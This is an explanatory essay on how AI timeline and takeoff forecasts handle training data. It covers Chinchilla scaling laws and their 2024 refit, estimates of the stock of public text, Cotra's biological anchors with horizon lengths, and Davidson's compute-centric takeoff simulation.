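# How forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff treat training data

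## What the data term is and why a forecast needs one

Forecasts of AI timelines estimate when AI systems will be able to do some broad class of work, such as most office jobs or AI research. Forecasts of takeoff estimate how fast AI improves from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it and beyond. Most quantitative forecasts start from computing power. The forecaster projects how much computation developers will use for training, how efficiently they will use it, and what abilities will result.

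Training also requires data. Language models learn largely from trillions of words that people wrote and put on the web, and doubling chip production does not double the amount people write. The data term is the part of a forecasting model that represents this input. A modeller can include it as a variable, let it follow from other assumptions, or leave it out. A forecast without a data term still makes an implicit assumption about data, because the trends it extrapolates come from years in which training sets grew alongside compute.

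### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters (N). Software cuts the training text into tokens, pieces of about three quarters of an English word, and D stands for their number. During training the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm then nudges every parameter so that the prediction would have been a little better. This takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, roughly two for the prediction and four for the correction. Training compute (C), counted in floating-point operations or FLOP, is therefore

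C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

With a fixed compute budget, a developer must trade model size against the amount of training text. The usual advice before 2022 was to use ten times the compute for 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, they found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They attributed the earlier error partly to the use of one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were.

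They then tested the claim with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model with the same compute budget, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation:

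L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model. B/D^β, a data term in the literal sense, is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each one shrinks as N and D grow.

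*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the 2022 values were wrong. The team, working at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, read 240 data points off the colours of a published chart and fitted the equation again. The original confidence intervals had puzzled them because intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The intervals were too narrow because the original fitting procedure averaged errors instead of summing them and so stopped too early, as a lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed. The 2022 paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to shift the data penalty by about 13% at a typical dataset size.

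| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The re-estimate brought the fit into agreement with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which was used to train Chinchilla and which the 2022 paper's two other methods also supported. The new values also show that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its penalty is about 0.05 for model size and 0.13 for data, a total of about 0.18, while Chinchilla's is about 0.08 for each, a total of about 0.16.

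The exponents α and β matter more to a forecaster than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is the compute budget. If α and β are equal, the ratio is the same at every scale. With the 2022 values, the ratio rises as the budget grows, but with the re-estimated values it falls slightly.

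The rule of 20 has two limits. First, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it only minimises the loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will "overtrain", that is, train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Larger models tend to be closer to the rule. A table in Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists Qwen2-72B at about 96 and Nemotron-4 340B at about 26. Second, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts larger held-out runs less well, and that the errors grow with the gap in compute.

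### A run of 10²⁹ FLOP and the stock of text

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times the compute of GPT-4. This is the low end of the range that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* derives from the supply of AI chips. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the model would have about 29 trillion parameters and train on about 580 trillion tokens.

The answer depends on the rule. If the fitted formula sets the ratio at this scale, the re-estimated values give about 480 trillion tokens and the 2022 values give about 1,700 trillion. A fitting error in a 2022 paper can therefore change the projected demand for text by a factor of three and a half.

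*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The example run needs nearly twice the central estimate, but that amount is still within the interval. Overtraining by a factor of five, to 100 tokens per parameter, would raise the requirement to about 1,300 trillion tokens, above the interval's upper end.

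The long version of the work, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) posted under the same title and later revised, builds the estimate in stages. Google's index holds roughly 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimate that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion raw tokens. (Common Crawl, the open archive behind most public datasets, has about 130 trillion, and the whole web, including private platforms, has perhaps 3,100 trillion.) They judge that developers can use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting the model much. They also assume that training on the same text repeatedly can multiply the effective amount by up to five.

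They project that training sets will catch up with the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year, at around 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also counts images, video and audio, so it allows for more data. It estimates the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. The example is near the bottom of that range.

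Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because a developer can keep enlarging the model while D stays fixed. The size penalty in the formula then shrinks towards zero while B/D^β stays constant, so the loss flattens out at E + B/D^β. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this allows the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of well-balanced scaling before the plateau.

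### Effective compute and software progress

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Forecasters use "software progress" to mean the yearly fall in the compute required. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain since some base year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. With that multiplier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 amounts to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, using 2019 as the base year. A single multiplier is a simplification, because some improvements save more at large scale than at small scale.

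"Software" here includes data as well as algorithms. An explainer in Epoch AI's newsletter defines software progress as needing less training compute for the same capability "through better algorithms or data", and lists filtering training text as an example. A forecaster who extends the past rate of software progress therefore also assumes that data will keep improving as it did before, even if the model never uses the word "data".

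### How easily compute replaces data

If text runs short, can more computation make up for it? Economists express the answer as the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that output Y depends with equal weight on compute and data:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Both inputs start at 1. Compute then rises a hundredfold and data does not change.

| σ | Usual name | Output afterwards |
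|---|---|---|
| infinite | perfect substitutes | 50.5 times as high |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 10 times as high |
| 0.5 | (no usual name) | just under 2 times as high |
| 0 | fixed proportions | unchanged |

With perfect substitutes, enough compute can make up for any lack of data. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a 1% rise in compute always adds the same percentage to output, however scarce data has become, so scarcity slows growth but never caps it. With fixed proportions, extra compute adds nothing to output. At any value below 1, output has a ceiling however much compute is added. In the row for 0.5, that ceiling is exactly twice the starting level.

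The Chinchilla formula already contains an elasticity of this sort. When α and β are equal, its two penalties combine N and D in this way, with σ = 1/(1+α), or about 0.74, which is why its loss curve flattens when text runs out. But this σ is between model size and fresh text, for one type of network and one training method. A whole laboratory can also buy, clean and generate data, so its σ between compute and data is a different number.

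### The growth law for research and the parameter r

Takeoff models need a further ingredient, a law for how research effort turns into better software. Most descend from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues start from it too. With S for software efficiency and R for research effort (their letters differ, to no effect),

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−θ)

λ is the payoff to having more researchers at work at once, and it falls below 1 if they get in each other's way. θ is the degree to which ideas get harder to find as S rises. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R^λ/S^θ. If θ is above zero and effort stays constant, growth slows down, and Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep up a steady pace.

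The ratio λ/θ, called r, measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. During steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles in a year and efficiency doubles 1.2 times that year, r is 1.2.

Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so S replaces R and the growth rate becomes S^(λ−θ). This rate rises over time if λ exceeds θ, which is the same as r being above 1. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, while with r = 0.8 each takes about 19% longer and progress slows. Accelerating progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips is called a software intelligence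 explosion. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Measured software efficiency includes gains from better data. Cunningham and colleagues count human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments as research effort, but not data that a laboratory bought. A gain from purchased data would therefore raise the estimate of r as though research had produced it. Their condition for acceleration also multiplies r by two other factors. One is the response of AI capabilities to software efficiency, and a lack of good data is one of the things that could weaken that response.

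### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can mean several things. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adopts a distinction it credits to Herbie Bradley.

Quantity means more of what the developer already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more programming exercises at the same level of difficulty. Quality means data that teaches the same skills but demonstrates them better, such as an expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem. Removing bad examples also raises quality, although it leaves less data. Coverage means data that teaches knowledge and skills the existing dataset lacks. Forethought's examples are operating factory machines and building a financial model in a spreadsheet, for which the existing data shows only the finished spreadsheets.

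D in the Chinchilla formula is the number of training tokens, whatever their quality. Villalobos and colleagues point out that quality has no accepted measure. They call one dataset better than another if it yields a better model at similar size, and they account for quality by discarding part of the data stock. Better text may also change the formula itself. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Coverage is even harder to express. The loss is an average over text of the kind the model trained on, so it can fall steadily while the model learns nothing about a job that nobody wrote down. We can't tell from a count of 300 trillion tokens how many of them show someone choosing which experiment to run next.

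### Four ways to treat data in a model

A forecast can derive its data requirement from compute or from model size. Villalobos and colleagues use compute for half of their demand projection, with the formula D = √(20C/6), which is the rule of 20 rearranged. The other half extends the historical growth of language-model datasets, about 2.4 times a year. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report uses model size. When a forecast derives its data requirement in either way, demand for data follows from its other assumptions, and a shortage can appear only if the modeller compares that demand with a supply.

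A modeller can also leave data out. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, AI capabilities depend only on software efficiency and training compute. The same equations can reflect different assumptions about data. The modeller may expect data to keep pace with compute, as it did in the past, or may count data's contribution as part of software progress. The modeller may also believe that better software will need less data. Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets one token contribute as much to training as several did before.

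The next model in their paper treats data as a separate input, alongside software efficiency and training compute. The modeller must now specify how strongly capabilities respond to data, how well the other inputs can substitute for it (measured by σ), and what determines its supply. The supply can be a fixed stock, follow a slow trend, or grow with the economy. In a later version of the model, more capable AI raises economic output, higher output brings more data, and the additional data raises capabilities again. In this type of model, a data shortage can slow a takeoff and a data boom can speed one up.

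Finally, compute can produce the data. A model writes text, or attempts problems that a program can check, and the results are used to train its successor. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is not far from their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so a model the size of the one in the example could write all 580 trillion tokens with about a third of the compute of the training run. This assumes that every token is worth keeping and that none took long deliberation. Forethought expects that, to produce better data than people can supply, AI systems would have to spend a great deal of scarce compute on thinking before they write. The modeller then has to supply a figure for the FLOP needed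 per useful token.

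## Timeline models that derive data needs from model size

A forecaster who knows how large a model has to be can use a scaling rule to work out how much data it needs. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) builds the best-known timeline forecast on this idea. Ajeya Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. She defined transformative AI (TAI) as software that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast, so that it doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. She asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were running.

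She split the question in two. The first half asks how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and the second asks when someone could pay for it. Data enters only the first half. For a model that resembles existing neural networks, the requirement is a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second (three or four words when reading). P is the model's number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points it must learn from, and H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds in each data point.

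### From a brain to a parameter count

F comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power by Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. The central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

Cotra raised this to 10¹⁶ for a transformative model. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she explained the increase as the net result of two adjustments. A transformative model need not do everything a person can, which might lower the estimate by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (she compares cameras with eyes), which might raise it by a factor of a hundred.

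Cotra calculated the parameter count from F. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she judged that between 0.1 and 10 such passes per second would match the pace of human speech and reactions. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, and dividing 10¹⁶ by 30 gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ (300 trillion) parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

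### Data points and their length

Cotra based her data rule on learning theory and measurements of existing models. Her central estimate for the exponent α is about 0.8, so a model with twice the parameters needs about 1.74 times the data points. With K at 1,700, as in her worked example, a model with 300 trillion parameters needs about 650 trillion data points, or roughly two per parameter.

The amount of experience in a data point depends on the horizon length, which is how long a learner must act before it gets any sign of whether it did well. For a language model, this can be one word, since each prediction can be checked immediately. A program that learns StarCraft from wins and losses alone gets one data point per game, after about ten minutes. Cotra's other examples in the interview with Filan are an hour spent on a mathematics problem before checking the answer, and an animal's whole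 life, where the feedback is whether it reproduced.

A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. If an image classifier gets feedback on only a random half of its guesses, it needs more images, but it can process them all at once. A robot that makes coffee has to finish the steps in order before anyone can judge the coffee. Cotra was willing to assume that existing scaling trends already included typical noise, but she did not assume the same for horizons, because they had been growing, from about seven seconds in the Atari work of 2015 to five or ten minutes in the Dota and StarCraft systems of 2020.

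She divided the plausible range into three bands, each a thousand times as long as the one before. Short horizons run from one subjective second to 17 minutes, medium ones to about 12 days, and long ones to 32 years. The table shows the formula's results at the midpoints of the short and long bands.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a data point (H) | 32 seconds | 1 year |
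| Computation per subjective second (F) | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Data points (K × P^α) | 650 trillion | 650 trillion |
| Total experience | 660 million years | 650 trillion years |
| Training compute | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP |

The brain, the model and the scaling rule are identical in the two columns, so the millionfold difference in compute comes entirely from an assumption about data. Recordings of people could conceivably supply 660 million years of experience, which the whole human population lives through in about a month, but they could never supply 650 trillion years, which would take the same population some 80,000 years to live through.

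Cotra combined probability distributions instead of multiplying central values. Her medians are about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium and 10³⁸ for long, somewhat lower than the products in the table. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

### The six anchors and their weights

The bands are three of the six "biological anchors" in the title, and the other three change or drop the data rule. The genome anchor keeps the formula but cuts the parameter count to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome, and sets the horizon at one year or more. The lifetime anchor takes the computation a brain performs in its first 32 years, 10²⁴ FLOP, and multiplies it by a thousand. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds.

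| Anchor | What sets the amount of training data | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human upbringing, with a margin | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | scaling rule, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | scaling rule for 750 million parameters, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | scaling rule, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
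| Neural network, long horizon | scaling rule, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | no separate data estimate | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | no estimate | above the evolution anchor | 10% |

The lifetime median reflects Cotra's decision to cut the probability of low values. She reasoned that if 10²⁷ FLOP or less were enough, some company would probably have trained such a model already.

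Secondary accounts give different weights from the report. A 2022 summary from Epoch AI gives 15% to the short horizon, 30% to the medium and 20% to the long, and a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, repeats those numbers. The three neural network anchors total 65% in both the report and these accounts, but the accounts move five points from the short horizon to the long one. The table uses the report's weights. The report's text also gives a combined weight of 35% to the three hypotheses that require the least compute, which is correct only if the short horizon has 20%.

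Cotra gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected training methods to shorten a naturally long horizon by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but was less sure about a factor of a million.

### Why the horizon might be long, and how it could shrink

Cotra's case for long horizons begins with how much practice neural networks need. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens amount to about 3,000 years of reading at human speed. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, played for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while human professionals train for a few. A model that took over a large part of the economy would have to learn unfamiliar jobs about as quickly as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. She expected them to use ordinary training to find a model that is itself a good learner, an approach known as meta-learning. Telling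 which of two similar models learns a trade faster may require watching both learn it, which takes months. Evolution was subject to the same delay, since it selected animals over generations lasting months or years.

She applied the idea to a smaller problem, a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour and a network of 3 billion parameters, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, the formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. (The printed calculation uses 10¹¹ parameters, but the result fits 3 billion.) On this view, nobody had built such a model because nobody would have paid that much.

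Cotra lists several ways to avoid training on a long horizon. People can reward each step that they expect to help later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A developer can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps into a long argument, and then train the model to reach the same conclusion directly. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. The long-range part of a task may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota program learned with a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts twenty, and it won mainly through fast combat, since its strategy was only mediocre.

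A real training run would mix data points with many horizon lengths, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra modelled horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20%. Cotra could not have determined by experiment in 2020 which share was closer to the truth, and she reports that people's differing intuitions about it explained much of their disagreement about timelines.

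### Whether the data would exist

The formula gives the amount of experience a model needs, but not whether anyone could obtain that much. On that question, the report argues for some claims and assumes others.

Cotra names specific data sources for short horizons. A developer could train a customer service model on transcripts of recorded calls, then improve it with callers' ratings. TabNine, a code completion tool from 2019, had already been trained on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Factory robots could practise partly in simulation. Cotra cautions that training some of these models might not yet be practical, and claims only that a large enough model trained on a typical amount of data would do the work.

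For long horizons, Cotra sketches a method in which many copies of an agent compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, generating their own experience in episodes that last several subjective years. She cites an OpenAI experiment as a very small-scale application of the idea. In it, small teams of agents played hide-and-seek and discovered strategies nobody had taught them. The simulation would have to run far faster than real time, so people could take part in only a tiny share of the training. Cotra expected the simulated world to need much less computation than the agent, but she doesn't estimate what it would cost to design worlds rich enough to teach economically useful skills. This is the weakest part of the data argument, because the long-horizon anchor depends on such worlds.

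When she estimates the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, she adds the condition "even given access to the requisite data and environments". The half of the model that forecasts affordability has no term for data either. According to Epoch AI's summary, it projects trends in algorithmic efficiency, the price of computation, and developers' willingness to spend. It does not include the price of a human expert's time.

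Cotra acknowledged this gap, telling Filan that missing data and environments could delay transformative AI even after the computation became affordable. She counted this among the reasons her model's forecast might be too early, but thought considerations outside the model mattered less than the uncertainty within it, where the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that the difficulty of getting data and environments for crucial tasks could make transformative AI take a very long time and was "essentially not modeled".

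One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released her work, argued that people who think data is the bottleneck can still use her framework. They would raise the 2020 requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. This is formally correct, but they would have to supply the data trend themselves, because the report doesn't estimate it.

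### The central case with 20 tokens per parameter

Two years later, the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues raised the exponent in Cotra's data rule from 0.8 to 1. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the new exponent would raise training compute tenfold for a transformative model 100,000 times as large as current ones (100,000^0.2 = 10). This would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone who relies on the neural network anchors. Another commenter replied that the paper should shorten timelines on balance, because developers could use its findings to reach any given level of performance with less compute.

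For Cotra's central model of 300 trillion parameters, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives

D = 20 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens,

or 6,000 trillion. That is about nine times the number of data points under her original rule, and if F and H stay the same, all three neural network estimates rise by that factor. If each data point is a single token, training compute (6 × N × D) comes to about 10³¹ FLOP, which happens to equal her published short-horizon median.

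The short-horizon anchor, which requires the least compute of the three neural network anchors, would need 20 times the stock of public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate, and nearly twice their figure for the whole web. The formula as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it requires somewhat less data. At this model size it calls for about 12 tokens per parameter, or 3,700 trillion tokens in all, which is still more than ten times the stock of public text. Only a supply that includes images, video or synthetic data comes close. A forecaster who adopts the short-horizon anchor because language models learn from single words is therefore also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that such a supply will appear.

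Another response is to doubt that the rule holds for a brain-sized model. In the comments on Nardo's *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (2022), one reader argued that people reach higher abilities with orders of magnitude less data, so a better learning method must exist and the scaling law describes only the current one. Cotra had considered this possibility in 2020. It is close to her lifetime anchor, which she gave 5% because she saw no plausible way to make networks learn that efficiently in the near future.

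### Objections to the horizon concept

The most direct criticism came from Epoch AI, where a researcher tried to make horizon length usable for forecasting and tentatively concluded that it can't be done. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* makes two main objections. The first is that horizon length is hard to measure. Measuring it for a given kind of task requires fitting a scaling law to that task, and even OpenAI's early scaling experiments on language got the exponent wrong. Few organisations could do better, and only for training methods that already exist.

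The second objection concerns the link between a task and the data needed to learn it. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it after months or years, so a naive application of the formula implies that learning to run a company takes up to 100 million times as much training. But a developer can train mostly on short tasks and add a small amount of training on the long task at the end. People who learn to run companies probably also get much of their feedback within hours or days. Nobody knows how to break a long task into such pieces or how to weight them, so an estimate based on the nature of the task will probably be too high.

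The same analysis also found some support for the concept. In reinforcement learning theory, a longer delay before the reward makes the learning signal noisier, so the learner needs proportionally more samples. The hypothesis may well be true for direct training, without transfer from other tasks or intermediate rewards. The researcher also conceded in the comments that Cotra's approach, a broad distribution over short, medium and long horizons, is still usable. The criticism is that nobody can narrow the distribution by thinking harder about the task, and that recent experience favours its shorter end.

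Part of Cotra's defence is that the median hardly depends on the weights. She told Filan that weighting all the anchors equally gave a similar median, as did using only the three neural network anchors, weighted equally. But the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years changed a good deal, and she cared most about the early dates.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the anchor based on seconds "is ruled out", citing measurements by the research organisation METR that show AI systems completing tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the experiences it learns from. Models that learned largely by predicting the next token can now do hours of programming, which is evidence that short data points can teach a model much of what it needs for long tasks.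 This doesn't settle the dispute, because developers have also added reinforcement learning on longer tasks, and work that takes months could still need long data points.

### How the forecast has fared

The report's main forecast was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. By 2026, most forecasters thought the median was much too late. The 2026 review attributes the error mainly to underestimating software progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate is about 200%. Total effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while her assumptions implied 3.6-fold. Her projections of spending and chip prices were close.

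Tom Davidson published a successor model in 2023, and the review takes its figures from John Crox's 2025 reassessment of that model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson took the training requirement from Cotra's method, so his starting point also depends on a guess about horizon length. Davidson's median date was 2043. Crox found that the same model gives 2030 with the updated growth rates.

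Astral Codex Ten also argues that the horizon hardly mattered, because the high and low anchors cancel out and the forecast barely changes if only the medium horizon remains. This is true of the weighted average, but someone who is confident in one anchor gets a very different date. The factor of a million between the short and long cases takes about eleven years to cross at 3.6-fold annual growth and about six at 10.7-fold. With faster software progress, a wrong data assumption shifts the forecast date less, but it still matters.

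The review doesn't mention data as a cause of the miss, and a data shortage would have made the forecast too early, not too late. But data may have affected the forecast through the software term. Cotra took her efficiency trend mainly from a study of image classifiers between 2012 and 2019, in which the computation needed to match an older program halved every 16 months. She then slowed the trend to allow for harder tasks. All the classifiers in that study learned from ImageNet, a fixed collection of labelled photographs, so the trend could not include any gain from better data. Estimates for language models generally do include such gains, so some of the gap between 30% and 200% may come from improvements in data. Astral Codex Ten instead attributes the gap to efficiency improving faster on hard, frontier tasks than on an easy one like matching the older program, and gives no separate figure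 for data.

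## Takeoff simulations with no separate data input

In Cotra's forecast, software, chip prices and spending follow trends that AI does not affect. Takeoff simulations add a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up those trends, which in turn leads to better AI. Several later simulations draw on the one Davidson (2023) built in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

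He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could make the switch profitably, and within a year if they made it a priority. The world must also have enough chips to run the AI systems needed to replace everyone doing the task.

### How Davidson's model runs

The simulation moves forward in short steps of time. Each step begins by multiplying three quantities:

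Effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A curve then converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can perform. In the central case, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP for all of them, both assuming 2020 algorithms. Davidson calls the ratio between these two amounts the effective FLOP gap. It is four orders of magnitude in the central case, and he considered anything from one to eight plausible. According to the full version of the work, *Takeoff speeds report*, this number alone fixes the shape of the curve. Each further order of magnitude adds more tasks than the one before, and the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks, measured in orders of magnitude, is always half the distance from 20% to 100%. In the central case, AI can therefore do 1% of tasks at about 10³⁰ FLOP.

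Next, the simulation calculates how much automation raises output. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. AI systems can also do far more of the automated work than people did, but the tasks that people still do limit the benefit. Davidson's best guess is that automating a share x of tasks can multiply output by at most 1/(1−x)³, which is a factor of eight when x is one half. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.67. He applied the same reasoning to the world economy, chip research and software research.

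More research then improves hardware and software according to Jones's published growth law. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. A larger economy also spends more on training. Once AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a cap, and the labour and capital in chip research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%. The simulation uses the new values of the three quantities in its next step.

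### From four orders of magnitude to three years

Davidson first estimated the speed without any automation. Effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and by 0.4 once the largest run could take no greater share of the chips. At an average of 0.5, crossing the gap takes eight years. The full simulation includes more bottlenecks, which raise this to about 12 years, and AI automation then cuts it to about five. (A table in *Takeoff speeds report* gives 14 years without automation and five with it.)

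Takeoff lasts five years with every parameter set to its best guess, but the median is about three years when the simulation is run many times with randomly drawn values. In some draws, full automation is easy to reach. The gap can't be wide in these draws, because if it were, existing systems would already be doing much of the world's work. This lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which shortens the takeoff to about four years. Some draws also make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which brings the median down to about three. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.8 and 12.5 years.

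### Data in the estimate of the gap

Davidson lists as a limitation of his framework that it models software and compute as inputs "but not data/environments". Data still affects the result, because much of his evidence for the size of the gap depends on an assumption about data.

One piece of evidence is the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took a training run about 300 times as large. Davidson guessed that two more steps like that might close the gap, which suggests the gap is about five orders of magnitude. But GPT-3 also learned from far more text, so the comparison measures the combined effect of compute and data.

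Davidson also used brain size to estimate the gap. People with 10% more brain volume score about five IQ points higher on average. Extrapolating "heroically", as he put it, he credited a brain ten times as large with another 120 points, enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, which would make the gap two orders of magnitude. Or it might need ten times as much, as a larger brain does over one lifetime, which would make the gap one order of magnitude. The estimates differ because the first lets training data grow with the model, while the second fixes it at the amount a person gets while growing up.

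His argument from horizon length, a concept he took from Cotra, depends most directly on data. If AI can learn 20% of tasks from data points ten seconds long but needs month-long ones for the rest, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude.

### The token requirement behind the gap

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter can be used to work out the simulation's implicit assumptions about data. Under that rule, tokens grow with the square root of physical compute. Software gains require no additional tokens, at least in theory. The text needed to cross the gap therefore depends on how much of the 10,000-fold increase comes from hardware and spending.

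| How the gap is crossed | Increase in software efficiency | Increase in physical compute | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute alone | none | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| Davidson's eight-year estimate without automation | 12 times | 840 times | 29 times |
| Half from software (two orders of magnitude) | 100 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| Software alone | 10,000 times | none | none |

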